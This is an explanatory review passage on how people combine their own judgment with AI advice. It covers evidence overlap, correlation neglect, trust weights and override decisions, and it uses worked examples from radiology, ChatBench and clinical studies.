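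| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

A second radiologist's flag raised the yield from 5 to 14, while the AI's raised it to 97. One likely reason is that two radiologists look for much the same things. But a more accurate second reader would also raise the yield, even if it looked for the same things as the first. The panel also recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged, so it may have missed some cancers among them.

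### Shared cues and the overlap coefficient

To measure how much of the AI's evidence the human already has, Amin and colleagues model evidence as a pool of *cues*. The truth is a number, such as the size of a tumour, and each cue equals that number plus random noise that is independent across cues. The human and the AI each average the cues they have.

The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If one cue has a precision of 1, the average of *n* cues has a precision of *n*. Let the human have *h* cues and the AI *a* cues, with *s* cues in common. The overlap follows in three steps:

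- The variance of the human's error is 1/*h*.
- Only shared cues make the two errors move together. Each has a weight of 1/*h* in the human's average and 1/*a* in the AI's, so the covariance of the errors is *s*/(*ha*).
- Dividing the covariance by the variance shows how far the AI's error moves, on average, when the human's error moves by one unit.

The result is the *overlap coefficient*:

*λ* = *s*/*a*

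It equals the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. An ideal user subtracts the part of the AI's estimate that their own estimate predicts, and rescales the rest to (*A* − *λH*)/(1 − *λ*). The error in this new estimate is independent of the human's error, and its precision is

precision of the AI's new information = (1 − *λ*)² / (1/*a* − *λ*²/*h*)

Suppose the human and the AI each have 10 cues, and general knowledge about such patients is worth another 2 cues. The AI is equally accurate in every row of this table.

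| Overlap | New cues | Precision of the new information | Cut in the ideal user's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 6.7 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At an overlap of one half, the AI has 5 new cues, but its new information has a precision of only 3.3 because the AI reports a single average of old and new cues, which even the ideal user cannot fully separate. A person who knew which of their own cues the AI had used could subtract them and recover the full 5. In this model, telling people what evidence the AI has used therefore makes its report more useful to them.

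A human and an AI can pick up different cues from the same image. In the German screening study, the AI flagged 13 of 14 lobular cancers, a type that often forms no clear lump, while the average radiologist flagged 7. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the AI flagged 8 and the average radiologist flagged 10. The numbers are small, and the second difference could easily be due to chance.

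### Will overlap change as AI improves?

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work and may stay roughly constant as AI improves. Suppose a patient's records hold 1,000 cues that an AI can read, and the doctor knows 300 of them. An AI that picks up 100 at random shares about 30 with the doctor, and a better one that picks up 500 at random shares about 150, so the doctor already knows about 30% of the AI's cues in both cases. The better AI still helps more because it adds about 350 new cues instead of about 70.

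Giving the AI access to new records or sensors can raise or lower the overlap. If the hospital connects the AI to laboratory records with another 1,000 cues, of which the doctor knows 50, the doctor knows 350 of the 2,000 cues available to the AI, and overlap falls to 17.5%. If a microphone instead gives the AI 200 cues that the doctor had already picked up in conversation, overlap rises to about 42%. Doctors can also change the overlap, for example by spending less time on the image and more with the patient.

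The argument's weak point is its assumption that a better AI picks up more cues at random. Developers often train medical AI on labels that experts wrote, so the AI may well learn first what experts already see. The argument also requires that no single cue dominate the rest. Meehl's broken leg is such a cue, and average overlap would be a poor guide in that case.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) extended the overlap coefficient to yes-or-no decisions and estimated it from data in which people answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence before seeing an AI's response. Overlap was 0.07 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

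The differences between subjects support the idea that overlap depends on the field, and the difference between the two models shows that it also depends on the AI. The models came from different companies and differed in training data as well as ability, so comparing them can't settle whether overlap falls as AI improves. Kong and colleagues also had to infer people's evidence from their stated confidence, which is a rough measure. Their participants were online workers, and overlap between specialists and a medical AI could be much higher.

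### Dividing the gain into value and penalty

Marginal value describes what an ideal user could get from the AI. Real users get less, and Amin and colleagues' main theorem states how much less:

realised gain = marginal value of the AI − penalty for imperfect use

The realised gain is the human's loss when deciding alone minus the team's loss. The penalty is the average distance between the team's decisions and those an ideal user would have made with the same evidence. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person decides worse with the AI than without it.

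The theorem is easy to check for squared error. Suppose the evidence in a case supports a probability of 30% and the person reports 50%. Their expected squared error is 0.25. An ideal user would report 30% and have an expected squared error of 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the squared distance between 30% and 50%. Averaging such differences over all cases gives the penalty.

The proof covers *Bregman losses*, a family that includes squared error and the logarithmic loss often used to train AI. For these losses, the best report is always the average outcome that the evidence supports. If accuracy is the measure instead, one can still define the penalty as the team's loss minus the ideal user's, and the equation holds by definition, but the penalty is no longer a distance between probabilities. For example, if the threshold is 50%, someone who reports 45% when the evidence supports 30% still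 makes the right decision and incurs no penalty.

Two further assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the human has the same evidence with and without the AI, but a heat map on a scan may change where a radiologist looks. The second is that the human alone already makes ideal use of their evidence. People often don't, so an AI can also help by correcting how they use what they know. The realised gain can then exceed the marginal value.

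This seems to have happened in an experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The two AIs had average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. That gave it a marginal value of 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other. People's errors fell by about 6 points with either AI, more than both marginal values, though some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

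The AI with more to add helped people significantly more than the other AI only when the screen highlighted the features through which the AI's estimate added most to people's own guesses. With these highlights, errors fell by 6.9 points with that AI and 5.3 points with the other. Overall, the difference between the two AIs was not significant.

### The ideal user, and what is left for training

For an ideal user the penalty is zero, so the realised gain equals the marginal value, which is never negative. An ideal user also never does worse than the AI alone, because they can always copy it. Kong and colleagues show that in their model the ideal user is strictly more accurate than either source alone, unless the AI's evidence already includes all of the human's. If a team does worse than its AI, the cause must be how the person used the evidence.

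In Amin and colleagues' model, the AI's marginal value rises with its precision, falls as overlap grows, and falls as the human becomes more expert, in each case with the other two factors held fixed. Experts therefore gain less from a given AI than novices do, even if both use it perfectly.

Nobody is an ideal user, because an ideal user would have to know fully how reliable the person and the AI are, how often their errors coincide, and in which cases each tends to be right. In the example of the two hospitals with identical probabilities, an ideal user would know which hospital they were in.

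The knee radiologists' accuracy rose by one point with the AI, but it would have risen by four if they had copied the AI's answers. If their first answers were the best they could do alone, the AI's marginal value was at least four points and the penalty was at least three. Both may have been larger, because an ideal user might have done better than the AI, though even an ideal user would probably not have reached the 94% ceiling.

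Guo and colleagues estimated the AI's marginal value from data. They trained one statistical model to predict the truth from people's decisions and another to predict it from those decisions and the AI's output, then measured how much lower the second model's loss was. They applied the method to four online tasks in which 1,088 people had answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice reduced people's squared error by only 12% to 37% of the AI's marginal value.

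In a study of faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, but the final decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%. The participants were members of the public with little practice, and professionals might do better.

The method has also been applied to chest X-rays, with blood tests for heart problems as the truth. Radiologists' written reports and each of five AI models contained information that the other lacked. But a report leaves out much of what a radiologist knows, so the AI may add less to the radiologist's own knowledge than to the report.

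Teaching people to use an AI's output mainly reduces the penalty. Once the penalty is zero, more of this teaching can't help, because only the evidence then limits accuracy. With an overlap of 0.8 in the table above, even perfect use of the AI cuts squared error by only 8%, so the hospital might gain more by giving the AI records that its doctors haven't seen. Teaching doctors to read scans better adds to their own evidence, so it can make the team more accurate even while it reduces what the AI adds.

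## How much weight people give AI advice

Part of the penalty for imperfect use comes from giving the AI's evidence the wrong weight. Suppose a person and an equally capable AI both start at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and each moves to 80% for yes after seeing evidence. If their evidence was entirely separate, their odds of 4:1 multiply to 16:1, and the person should move to 94%. If the AI had only the person's evidence, its agreement adds nothing, and the person should stay at 80%. With an overlap of one half, the right probability is 86%. Someone who moves to 94% in all three situations shows *correlation neglect*, treating the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence when the two share sources.

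People can also give the AI's evidence too little or too much weight. Their *trust weight* is the weight they give it relative to the weight an ideal reasoner would. Suppose a person and an AI have separate evidence, and the person is 80% sure the answer is yes while the AI favours no. A person with a trust weight of 1 switches to no if the AI is more than 80% sure. Kong and colleagues estimate a trust weight of 0.285 for a group of online workers, at which the AI would have to be more than 99% sure before the person switched.

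### A model with two kinds of error

Kong and colleagues put both errors into one model. The person's evidence *H* and the AI's evidence *A* are log-odds, the logarithms of the odds that each gives to yes. Evidence for yes is then positive, evidence for no is negative, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The person answers yes if *w*₁*H* + *w*₂*A* is above zero, with these weights:

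*w*₁ = (*h* − *αλa*) / (*h* − *α*²*λ*²*a*)

*w*₂ = *β* × *h*(1 − *αλ*) / (*h* − *α*²*λ*²*a*)

- *h* and *a* are the capabilities of the human and the AI. Each is the number of cues that party has, multiplied by how informative one cue is.
- *λ* is the overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's cues that the human already has.
- *α* is the person's awareness of the overlap. At 0 they treat the AI's evidence as entirely separate, and at 1 they allow for the overlap fully, so *αλ* is the overlap they perceive.
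- *β* is the trust weight.

An ideal user has *α* = 1 and *β* = 1. If the user and the AI are equally capable, the ideal user gives each a weight of 1/(1 + *λ*), so both weights shrink as overlap grows. Someone with *α* = 0 gives their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of *β*, however much the evidence overlaps.

The team's accuracy is Φ(*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

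*r* = (*w*₁*h* + *w*₂*a*) / √[2(*w*₁²*h* + *w*₂²*a* + 2*w*₁*w*₂*λa*)]

The numerator is how strongly the weighted evidence points to the right answer on average, and the denominator is the noise in that evidence. The human's evidence contributes *w*₁²*h* to the noise and the AI's contributes *w*₂²*a*. The last term comes from shared cues, because a misleading cue that both parties have pushes the answer the wrong way twice. A human deciding alone has accuracy Φ(√(*h*/2)), so a human with a capability of 1 is right 76% of the time.

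Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes a yes-or-no answer, so only their ratio affects accuracy. Correlation neglect therefore doesn't reduce accuracy when the human and the AI are equally capable and the user has a trust weight of 1. This user weights the two equally, as the ideal user does, and gives the same answers. But ignoring the overlap makes the user too confident in them, like the person who moved to 94% when the evidence supported 86%.

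### Where the human, the AI or the team is best

For a person who ignores overlap completely, Kong and colleagues compare the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team, and map which is highest at each level of AI capability and overlap. The map has a region of complementarity, a region of *impairment*, where the human alone is best, and a region of *automation*, where the AI alone is best. Two boundaries separate them:

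the team beats the human if *a* > *h*(*β* + 2*λ* − 2) / *β*

the team beats the AI if *a* < *h*[2*β* − 1 + √((2*β* − 1)² + 8*βλ*)] / (4*βλ*)

The table applies these boundaries to a person who is right 76% of the time when working alone. The last three columns give the AI's own accuracy.

| Overlap | Trust weight | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | never | below 86% | above 86% |
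| 0.3 | 0.5 | never | below 83% | above 83% |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 74% | 74% to 77% | above 77% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | below 71% | 71% to 77% | above 77% |
| 1 | any | below 76% | never | above 76% |

Overlap between the person's information and the AI's narrows the range of AI accuracy over which the team does better than either alone. A weak AI adds too little new information to make up for the double counting, and a strong one soon does better without the person. However small the overlap, an AI that keeps improving eventually outperforms a team whose human ignores the overlap. An ideal user would never do worse than the AI alone. If one answer is more likely from the start, as with a rare disease, the person or the AI alone is best over a wider range of conditions.

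On this map, a hospital should withhold a weak AI's advice, show a moderately good AI's advice, and let a strong AI decide alone. This recommendation assumes that radiologists' errors are fixed. Training that made radiologists aware of overlap would move both boundaries and enlarge the middle region, where the hospital should show the advice.

### How a better AI can make the team worse

With an overlap of 0.9 and a trust weight of 1, the accuracy of the person in the table falls from 76.0% to 75.7% when they get advice from an AI that is right 56% of the time. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, it falls further, to 75.1%. The better AI has stronger evidence, but the person has already counted most of it. The team does better than the person alone only when the AI is right more than 74% of the time.

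These losses are small, as the accuracy formula implies they must be at this level of trust. With a trust weight of 1, double counting can put a person at most about 1.4 points below their unaided accuracy. With a trust weight of 2, the loss can reach about 3.5 points. Larger losses in yes-or-no decisions therefore need another explanation, such as excessive trust.

Undertrust can protect a person who ignores overlap. The trust weight that makes such a person most accurate is the ratio of the ideal user's two weights:

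best trust weight = *h*(1 − *λ*) / (*h* − *λa*)

For the AI that is right 65% of the time, the best trust weight is about 0.14, which brings the team's accuracy back to just above 76%. The person still counts the overlap twice, but the second count has too little weight to do much harm. The best trust weight is below 1 when the AI is weaker than the person, exactly 1 when they are equally capable, and above 1 when the AI is stronger. In this model, teaching people to be more sceptical therefore helps only if the AI is weaker than they are and they ignore the overlap. Kong and colleagues prove that undertrust can never help when the AI is at least as capable as the person.

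Double counting does more damage when the person must estimate a number, such as the size of a tumour. An earlier version of the model, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, covers this case. The cues have normally distributed errors, and the person knows how precise each party is but treats the two as independent. If general knowledge is worth *k* cues, the team's expected squared error is

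1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *a*

The first term is the error there would be if the evidence were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds, both because the AI contributes less and because the person counts the shared evidence twice.

Suppose a radiologist has 100 cues, general knowledge is worth another 20, and the overlap is 0.8. An AI with 10 cues raises the radiologist's squared error by 3.7%, and a better AI with 30 cues raises it by 5.6%. The team beats the radiologist only if the AI has more than 72 cues, and it does worse than the AI alone if the AI has more than about 110. If the overlap is below one half, any AI helps. If it is above 0.92, no AI can produce complementarity with this radiologist. An estimate, unlike a yes-or-no decision, gets worse if the person moves it too far, even in the right direction.

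### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated the two parameters from ChatBench, an online study in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The study randomly assigned each worker to use either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates come from 2,199 pairs of answers by 315 of these workers, who answered before and after seeing the AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

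| AI | AI alone | Team | Team with simulated trust calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o alone was more accurate than workers teamed with it, which puts that team in the automation region. The team with Llama was slightly more accurate than Llama alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so that team lies near the boundary with complementarity. After accounting for whether the worker's first answer and the AI's answer were right, Kong and colleagues found no sign that workers responded differently to the two AIs.

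The estimated trust weight was 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.32. Workers still adopted GPT-4o's answer in 70% of disagreements, because its evidence was so strong that a little over a quarter of it was often enough. Kong and colleagues measured that evidence on each question by how often GPT-4o was right in about 50 attempts. If it was right every time, they counted it as 99.5% sure. A trust weight of 0.285 reduces that to the equivalent of an 82% probability, which is still higher than the 79% accuracy of workers who called themselves very confident.

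However, the workers saw a single response rather than those 50 attempts, and they may have given it little weight because they didn't know how reliable the AI was on that question. A low trust weight may therefore reflect missing information as much as distrust. The estimate also depends on treating a perfect record as 99.5% certainty. Other reasonable choices give trust weights between 0.22 and 0.37, all far below 1.

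Kong and colleagues ran a simulation to see what better-calibrated trust could achieve. When the worker and the AI disagreed, a rule chose the answer more likely to be right, as estimated from the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. This closed most of the gap to the AI alone but still didn't produce complementarity.

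With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The rule had only two rough numbers for each question, whereas the workers could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest that this extra information helped more than better calibration when the AI was weak. If so, teaching people to follow a fixed rule for when to trust the AI could make them worse at using a weaker model.

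ChatBench shows much less about correlation neglect. One estimation method gave an overlap awareness of 0.315 and another gave 1, the highest value the model allows. The data count against complete neglect but don't determine how high awareness is. The two methods also disagree about the overlap itself. The method that gave the trust weight of 0.285 put overlap at 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. The direct estimates were far lower, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with the two models in the opposite order. If the direct estimates are right, allowing for overlap would hardly change anyone's answers.

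### The radiology experiment

Correlation neglect should be easier to detect when the human and the AI examine the same image, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The 227 radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with the AI's predictions added, and with both added. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment and, in the main design, randomized the order of the conditions.

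The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each medical condition. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the structures around it.

About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools for radiology before the study. All received written instructions and a video, saw how the algorithm's accuracy compared with that of radiologists, and looked at 50 example patients with the AI's output. They had to pass a comprehension test before starting. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered the AI inaccurate.

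The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's was more accurate still, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. They also took about 4% longer. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

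The average of roughly zero hides gains and losses that cancelled out:

- When the AI was nearly certain that a finding was absent, its predictions made the radiologists more accurate. When the AI was unsure, with a probability in the middle of the range, they became less accurate.
- Radiologists who had been unsure without the AI improved with it. Those who had been confident that a finding was absent got worse.

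An ideal user would not get worse in any of these situations, so the radiologists must have made errors in combining the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues looked for those errors with a formula much like Kong and colleagues':

log-odds with the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × own log-odds

For an ideal user, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight. In an alternative version of the formula, the radiologist counts all the AI's evidence as if it were new, which is called correlation neglect.

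Fitting the formula requires readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI, which two of the three designs provided. It also requires an estimate of the correct probability given the radiologist's and the AI's evidence together. Agarwal and colleagues used machine learning to estimate this from the unaided readings, so they did not have to assume a particular form for the overlap. In the best-fitting version, *d* was close to 1 and *b* was smaller, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also ignored the overlap, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

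Of these errors, only ignoring overlap can explain why the AI did harm. Someone who merely gives the AI too little weight moves toward the right probability but stops too early, so if the AI changes their decision, they switch to the one an ideal user would make. Someone who ignores overlap can go past the right probability and cross the threshold for treatment when they should not.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist who notices a faint patch gives it a probability of 30%. The AI's prediction is based on the same patch and is also 30%. Compared with the base rate of 10%, that prediction nearly quadruples the odds, so a radiologist who counts it as new evidence raises their estimate to 62%. Even giving it half weight raises the estimate to 46%. The correct probability is still 30%, which is below the follow-up threshold of one third, so the AI's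 advice has led to an unnecessary follow-up. This may be how uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same data, which found that radiologists' characteristics and unaided accuracy did not predict how much the AI helped them. A hospital therefore could not easily have identified in advance which radiologists needed help using it. Because radiologists make errors in combining the evidence, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with AI advice should decide many more of the cases.

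Each participant used the AI in only 30 to 120 readings, and radiologists who work with a tool for years might learn where it repeats what they already know. The experiment suggests that accuracy figures, 50 examples and a short test are not enough to produce ideal use, but it can't show whether they helped at all, because every participant received them.

### The wrong amount of trust, or trust in the wrong cases

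Researchers often define *appropriate reliance* as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition judges people in hindsight and can lead to contradictory diagnoses. If a team does worse than its AI alone, people seem to have relied on the AI too little. But if most of the team's errors came from accepting wrong advice, they also seem to have relied on it too much.

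They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The appropriate level is the share in which an ideal user would do so, given what the person could know at the time. The accuracy a team loses compared with the ideal user then has two parts:

- *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the difference between the ideal user and someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but in the best possible cases.
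- *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. It is the difference between that well-chosen reliance and the real person's decisions.

The knee study shows how the calculation works. The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 507 readings, followed it in 67 and finished with 248 right answers. If they had followed it just as often but only when it was right, they would have had 290. With perfect hindsight they could have had all 507. They therefore lost 42 right answers because they followed the AI in the wrong readings and 217 because they followed it too rarely. The 217 is an upper limit, since nobody has perfect hindsight. But following the AI in 67 readings left almost no room for complementarity, because even a perfect choice of readings would have beaten the AI's 284 right answers by only 6.

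Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were, and the teams beat both the humans alone and the AI alone. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this was why explanations didn't help. But correcting it would have improved results very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

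In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user could barely have improved on it, so no training or display could have produced much complementarity. Still, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy did better than those who saw a heat map of its reasoning. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but those who saw the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

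In a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to predict first may bring their reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them recognise its mistakes.

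The split treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, which can fall between the two. The ideal user's performance is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a method that fits the data too closely overstates what that user could achieve without knowing the outcomes. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. They also acknowledge that training aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

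Kong and colleagues link their trust weight to reliance loss and overlap awareness to discrimination loss. The second link is weak, because a person can account perfectly for overlap and still fail to notice that a particular answer is wrong. The workers who used Llama seem to have noticed some wrong answers by reading its reasoning, and neither parameter describes that ability.

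## Overriding the AI and detecting its errors

A person who overrides an AI in a yes-or-no decision either corrects the AI's error or introduces a new one. Campagner and colleagues count both outcomes. They sort decisions by whether the human's first answer, the AI's output and the final decision were each right. This gives eight *reliance patterns*, listed here with their counts in the 1,548 knee readings.

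| Human at first | AI | Final decision | What happened | Knee readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | An agreed right answer stands | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The human abandons an agreed right answer | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The human rightly keeps their own answer | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The human gives in to wrong advice | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The human accepts right advice | 46 |
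| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The human wrongly keeps their own answer | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The human corrects an error both had made | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | An agreed wrong answer stands | 82 |

Giving in to wrong advice, the pattern expected from automation bias, happened only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues list a bias that might encourage each pattern, but the counts don't show why radiologists responded as they did. A radiologist who kept a wrong answer may have been stubborn, or may have had no sign that the AI was right this time.

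### When overrides put the team ahead

*Human correction* means that when the human's answer prevails over the AI's, the AI is wrong more often than right. *Algorithmic correction* means that when the AI's answer prevails over the human's, the human is wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the team never changes an agreed answer, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. For yes-or-no decisions, the proof takes four steps:

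1. The team and the AI can score differently only on overrides, where the final decision differs from the AI's output.
2. If agreed answers stand, every override is a case in which the human disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.
3. When two yes-or-no answers conflict, one of them is right. An override therefore gains a right answer if the AI was wrong and loses one if the AI was right.
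4. The team therefore beats the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, which is human correction.

Swapping the human and the AI in these steps shows that the team beats the human exactly when algorithmic correction holds.

Real teams do sometimes change agreed answers. Let *r* be the number of agreed wrong answers that the team corrects and *s* the number of agreed right answers that it spoils. Then

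team's lead over the AI = (own answer rightly kept − own answer wrongly kept) + (*r* − *s*)

team's lead over the human = (AI's answer rightly adopted − AI's answer wrongly adopted) + (*r* − *s*)

Complementarity requires both leads to be positive, which is Campagner and colleagues' general condition written in counts instead of probabilities. For the knee readings, the lead over the AI is (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46, and the lead over the radiologists' first answers is (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = 15.

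The radiologists wrongly kept their own answer in 238 readings. If they had accepted the AI's answer in 47 of these, only about a fifth, they would have beaten the AI by one reading, but they would have had to recognise which answers to change. Accepting the AI's answer more often at random would also have lost them some of the 202 readings in which they were right to resist it. Their accuracy would have moved towards the AI's 80% without passing it.

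When one member is known to be better, the team only needs to be compared with that member. If the team keeps every answer its members agree on, whether it is complementary depends only on human correction when the AI is better, and only on algorithmic correction when the human is better.

### Seven clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's output and answered again. The spinal and colorectal studies used real AI tools, and the other five used simulated ones. The last three columns cover only the cases in which either the clinician's first answer or the AI's output was right, but not both.

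| Task | Human | AI | Team | Kept own answer when AI was wrong | Kept own answer when AI was right | Share of kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% | 49% |
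| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% | 59% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% | 79% |

In all seven studies, the AI improved on the clinicians' first answers and algorithmic correction held. Complementarity appeared only in the last three. In the other four, human correction failed because fewer than half of the answers that clinicians kept when the AI disagreed were right.

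In the four failed studies, teams fell behind because clinicians rejected correct AI advice. They wrongly kept their own answer 1,339 times and wrongly gave in 169 times. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was the better team member in all four failures and the worse one in all three successes, which fits this explanation, but the clinicians' frequent refusal to change their answers does not. They may have defended their answers because they had already committed to them before seeing the AI's advice.

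The clinicians who used real AI tools were much better at recognising correct advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their answer in 19% and 23% of cases, compared with 59% to 84% in the simulated studies. This may be because a real AI tends to fail on images that also look odd to a doctor, while researchers who simulate an AI can put its errors on any image. However, the tasks and the clinicians also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation on these data. The spinal study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its nine-point gain over the better of clinician and AI is uncertain.

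In the colitis study, the clinicians finished with 70 more right answers than they started with. Of these, 33 came from cases where they had disagreed with the AI, and 37 came from cases where they had agreed with it but then changed their answer. Some of those corrections may have come from a second look at the video rather than from the AI.

### Appropriate reliance is a different standard

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) splits appropriate reliance into two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people whose initial answer is wrong accept correct advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people whose initial answer is correct reject wrong advice. The knee radiologists had a relative AI reliance of 16% and a relative self-reliance of 91%.

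Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, each more than half the time. The colitis clinicians failed this test because they accepted right advice only 34% of the time, yet their team was complementary. A team can also pass the test without being complementary. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80. The person accepts right advice in 50 of the 80 and rejects wrong advice in 12 of the 20, so both rates exceed one half. But the person gets only 62 cases right, and would have got 80 right by always following the AI.

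The two standards can give different results because the rates ignore how often each situation arises. Refusing right advice 30 times lowers accuracy more than rejecting wrong advice 12 times raises it, even though the person handled most cases of each kind well. The two standards give the same result if people wrongly refuse advice exactly as often as they wrongly accept it, and keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

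Some researchers instead report the share of all cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which this share rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the display added explanations and separate advice for each type of data. Participants had become more willing to accept advice in general, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its advice would have scored 75%. Across the experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right in about two thirds of those trials.

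### Rare errors are hard to catch profitably

Deciding whether to override an AI resembles deciding whether a smoke alarm means fire. In the language of *signal detection theory*, the person's *hit rate* is the share of the AI's errors that they override, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of its right answers that they override. If *q* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then

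share of overrides that are right = (hit rate × *q*) / (hit rate × *q* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *q*))

This share exceeds one half only if

hit rate / false-alarm rate > (1 − *q*) / *q*

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI and overrides 80% of the wrong ones (the hit rate) and 20% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the reviewer makes 240 correct overrides and 140 incorrect ones, which raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. If a better AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same reviewer makes 40 correct overrides and 190 incorrect ones. Only 17% of the overrides are then correct, and accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about 4% to keep accuracy at 95% with the same hit rate.

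The reviewer could also demand stronger evidence before stepping in. This lowers both rates, so the question is how well the reviewer can separate right answers from wrong ones at any level of strictness. Signal detection theory measures this sharpness with

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means that the person can't tell the AI's errors from its right answers at all. The reviewer's *d*′ is about 1.7. If suspicion follows a normal distribution, the best policy for a reviewer this sharp, with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, is to override only about 14 answers in 1,000. About nine of those overrides would be right, and accuracy would rise from 95% to about 95.5%. The reviewer would let 41 of the 50 errors through, because trying to catch them would do more harm than good.

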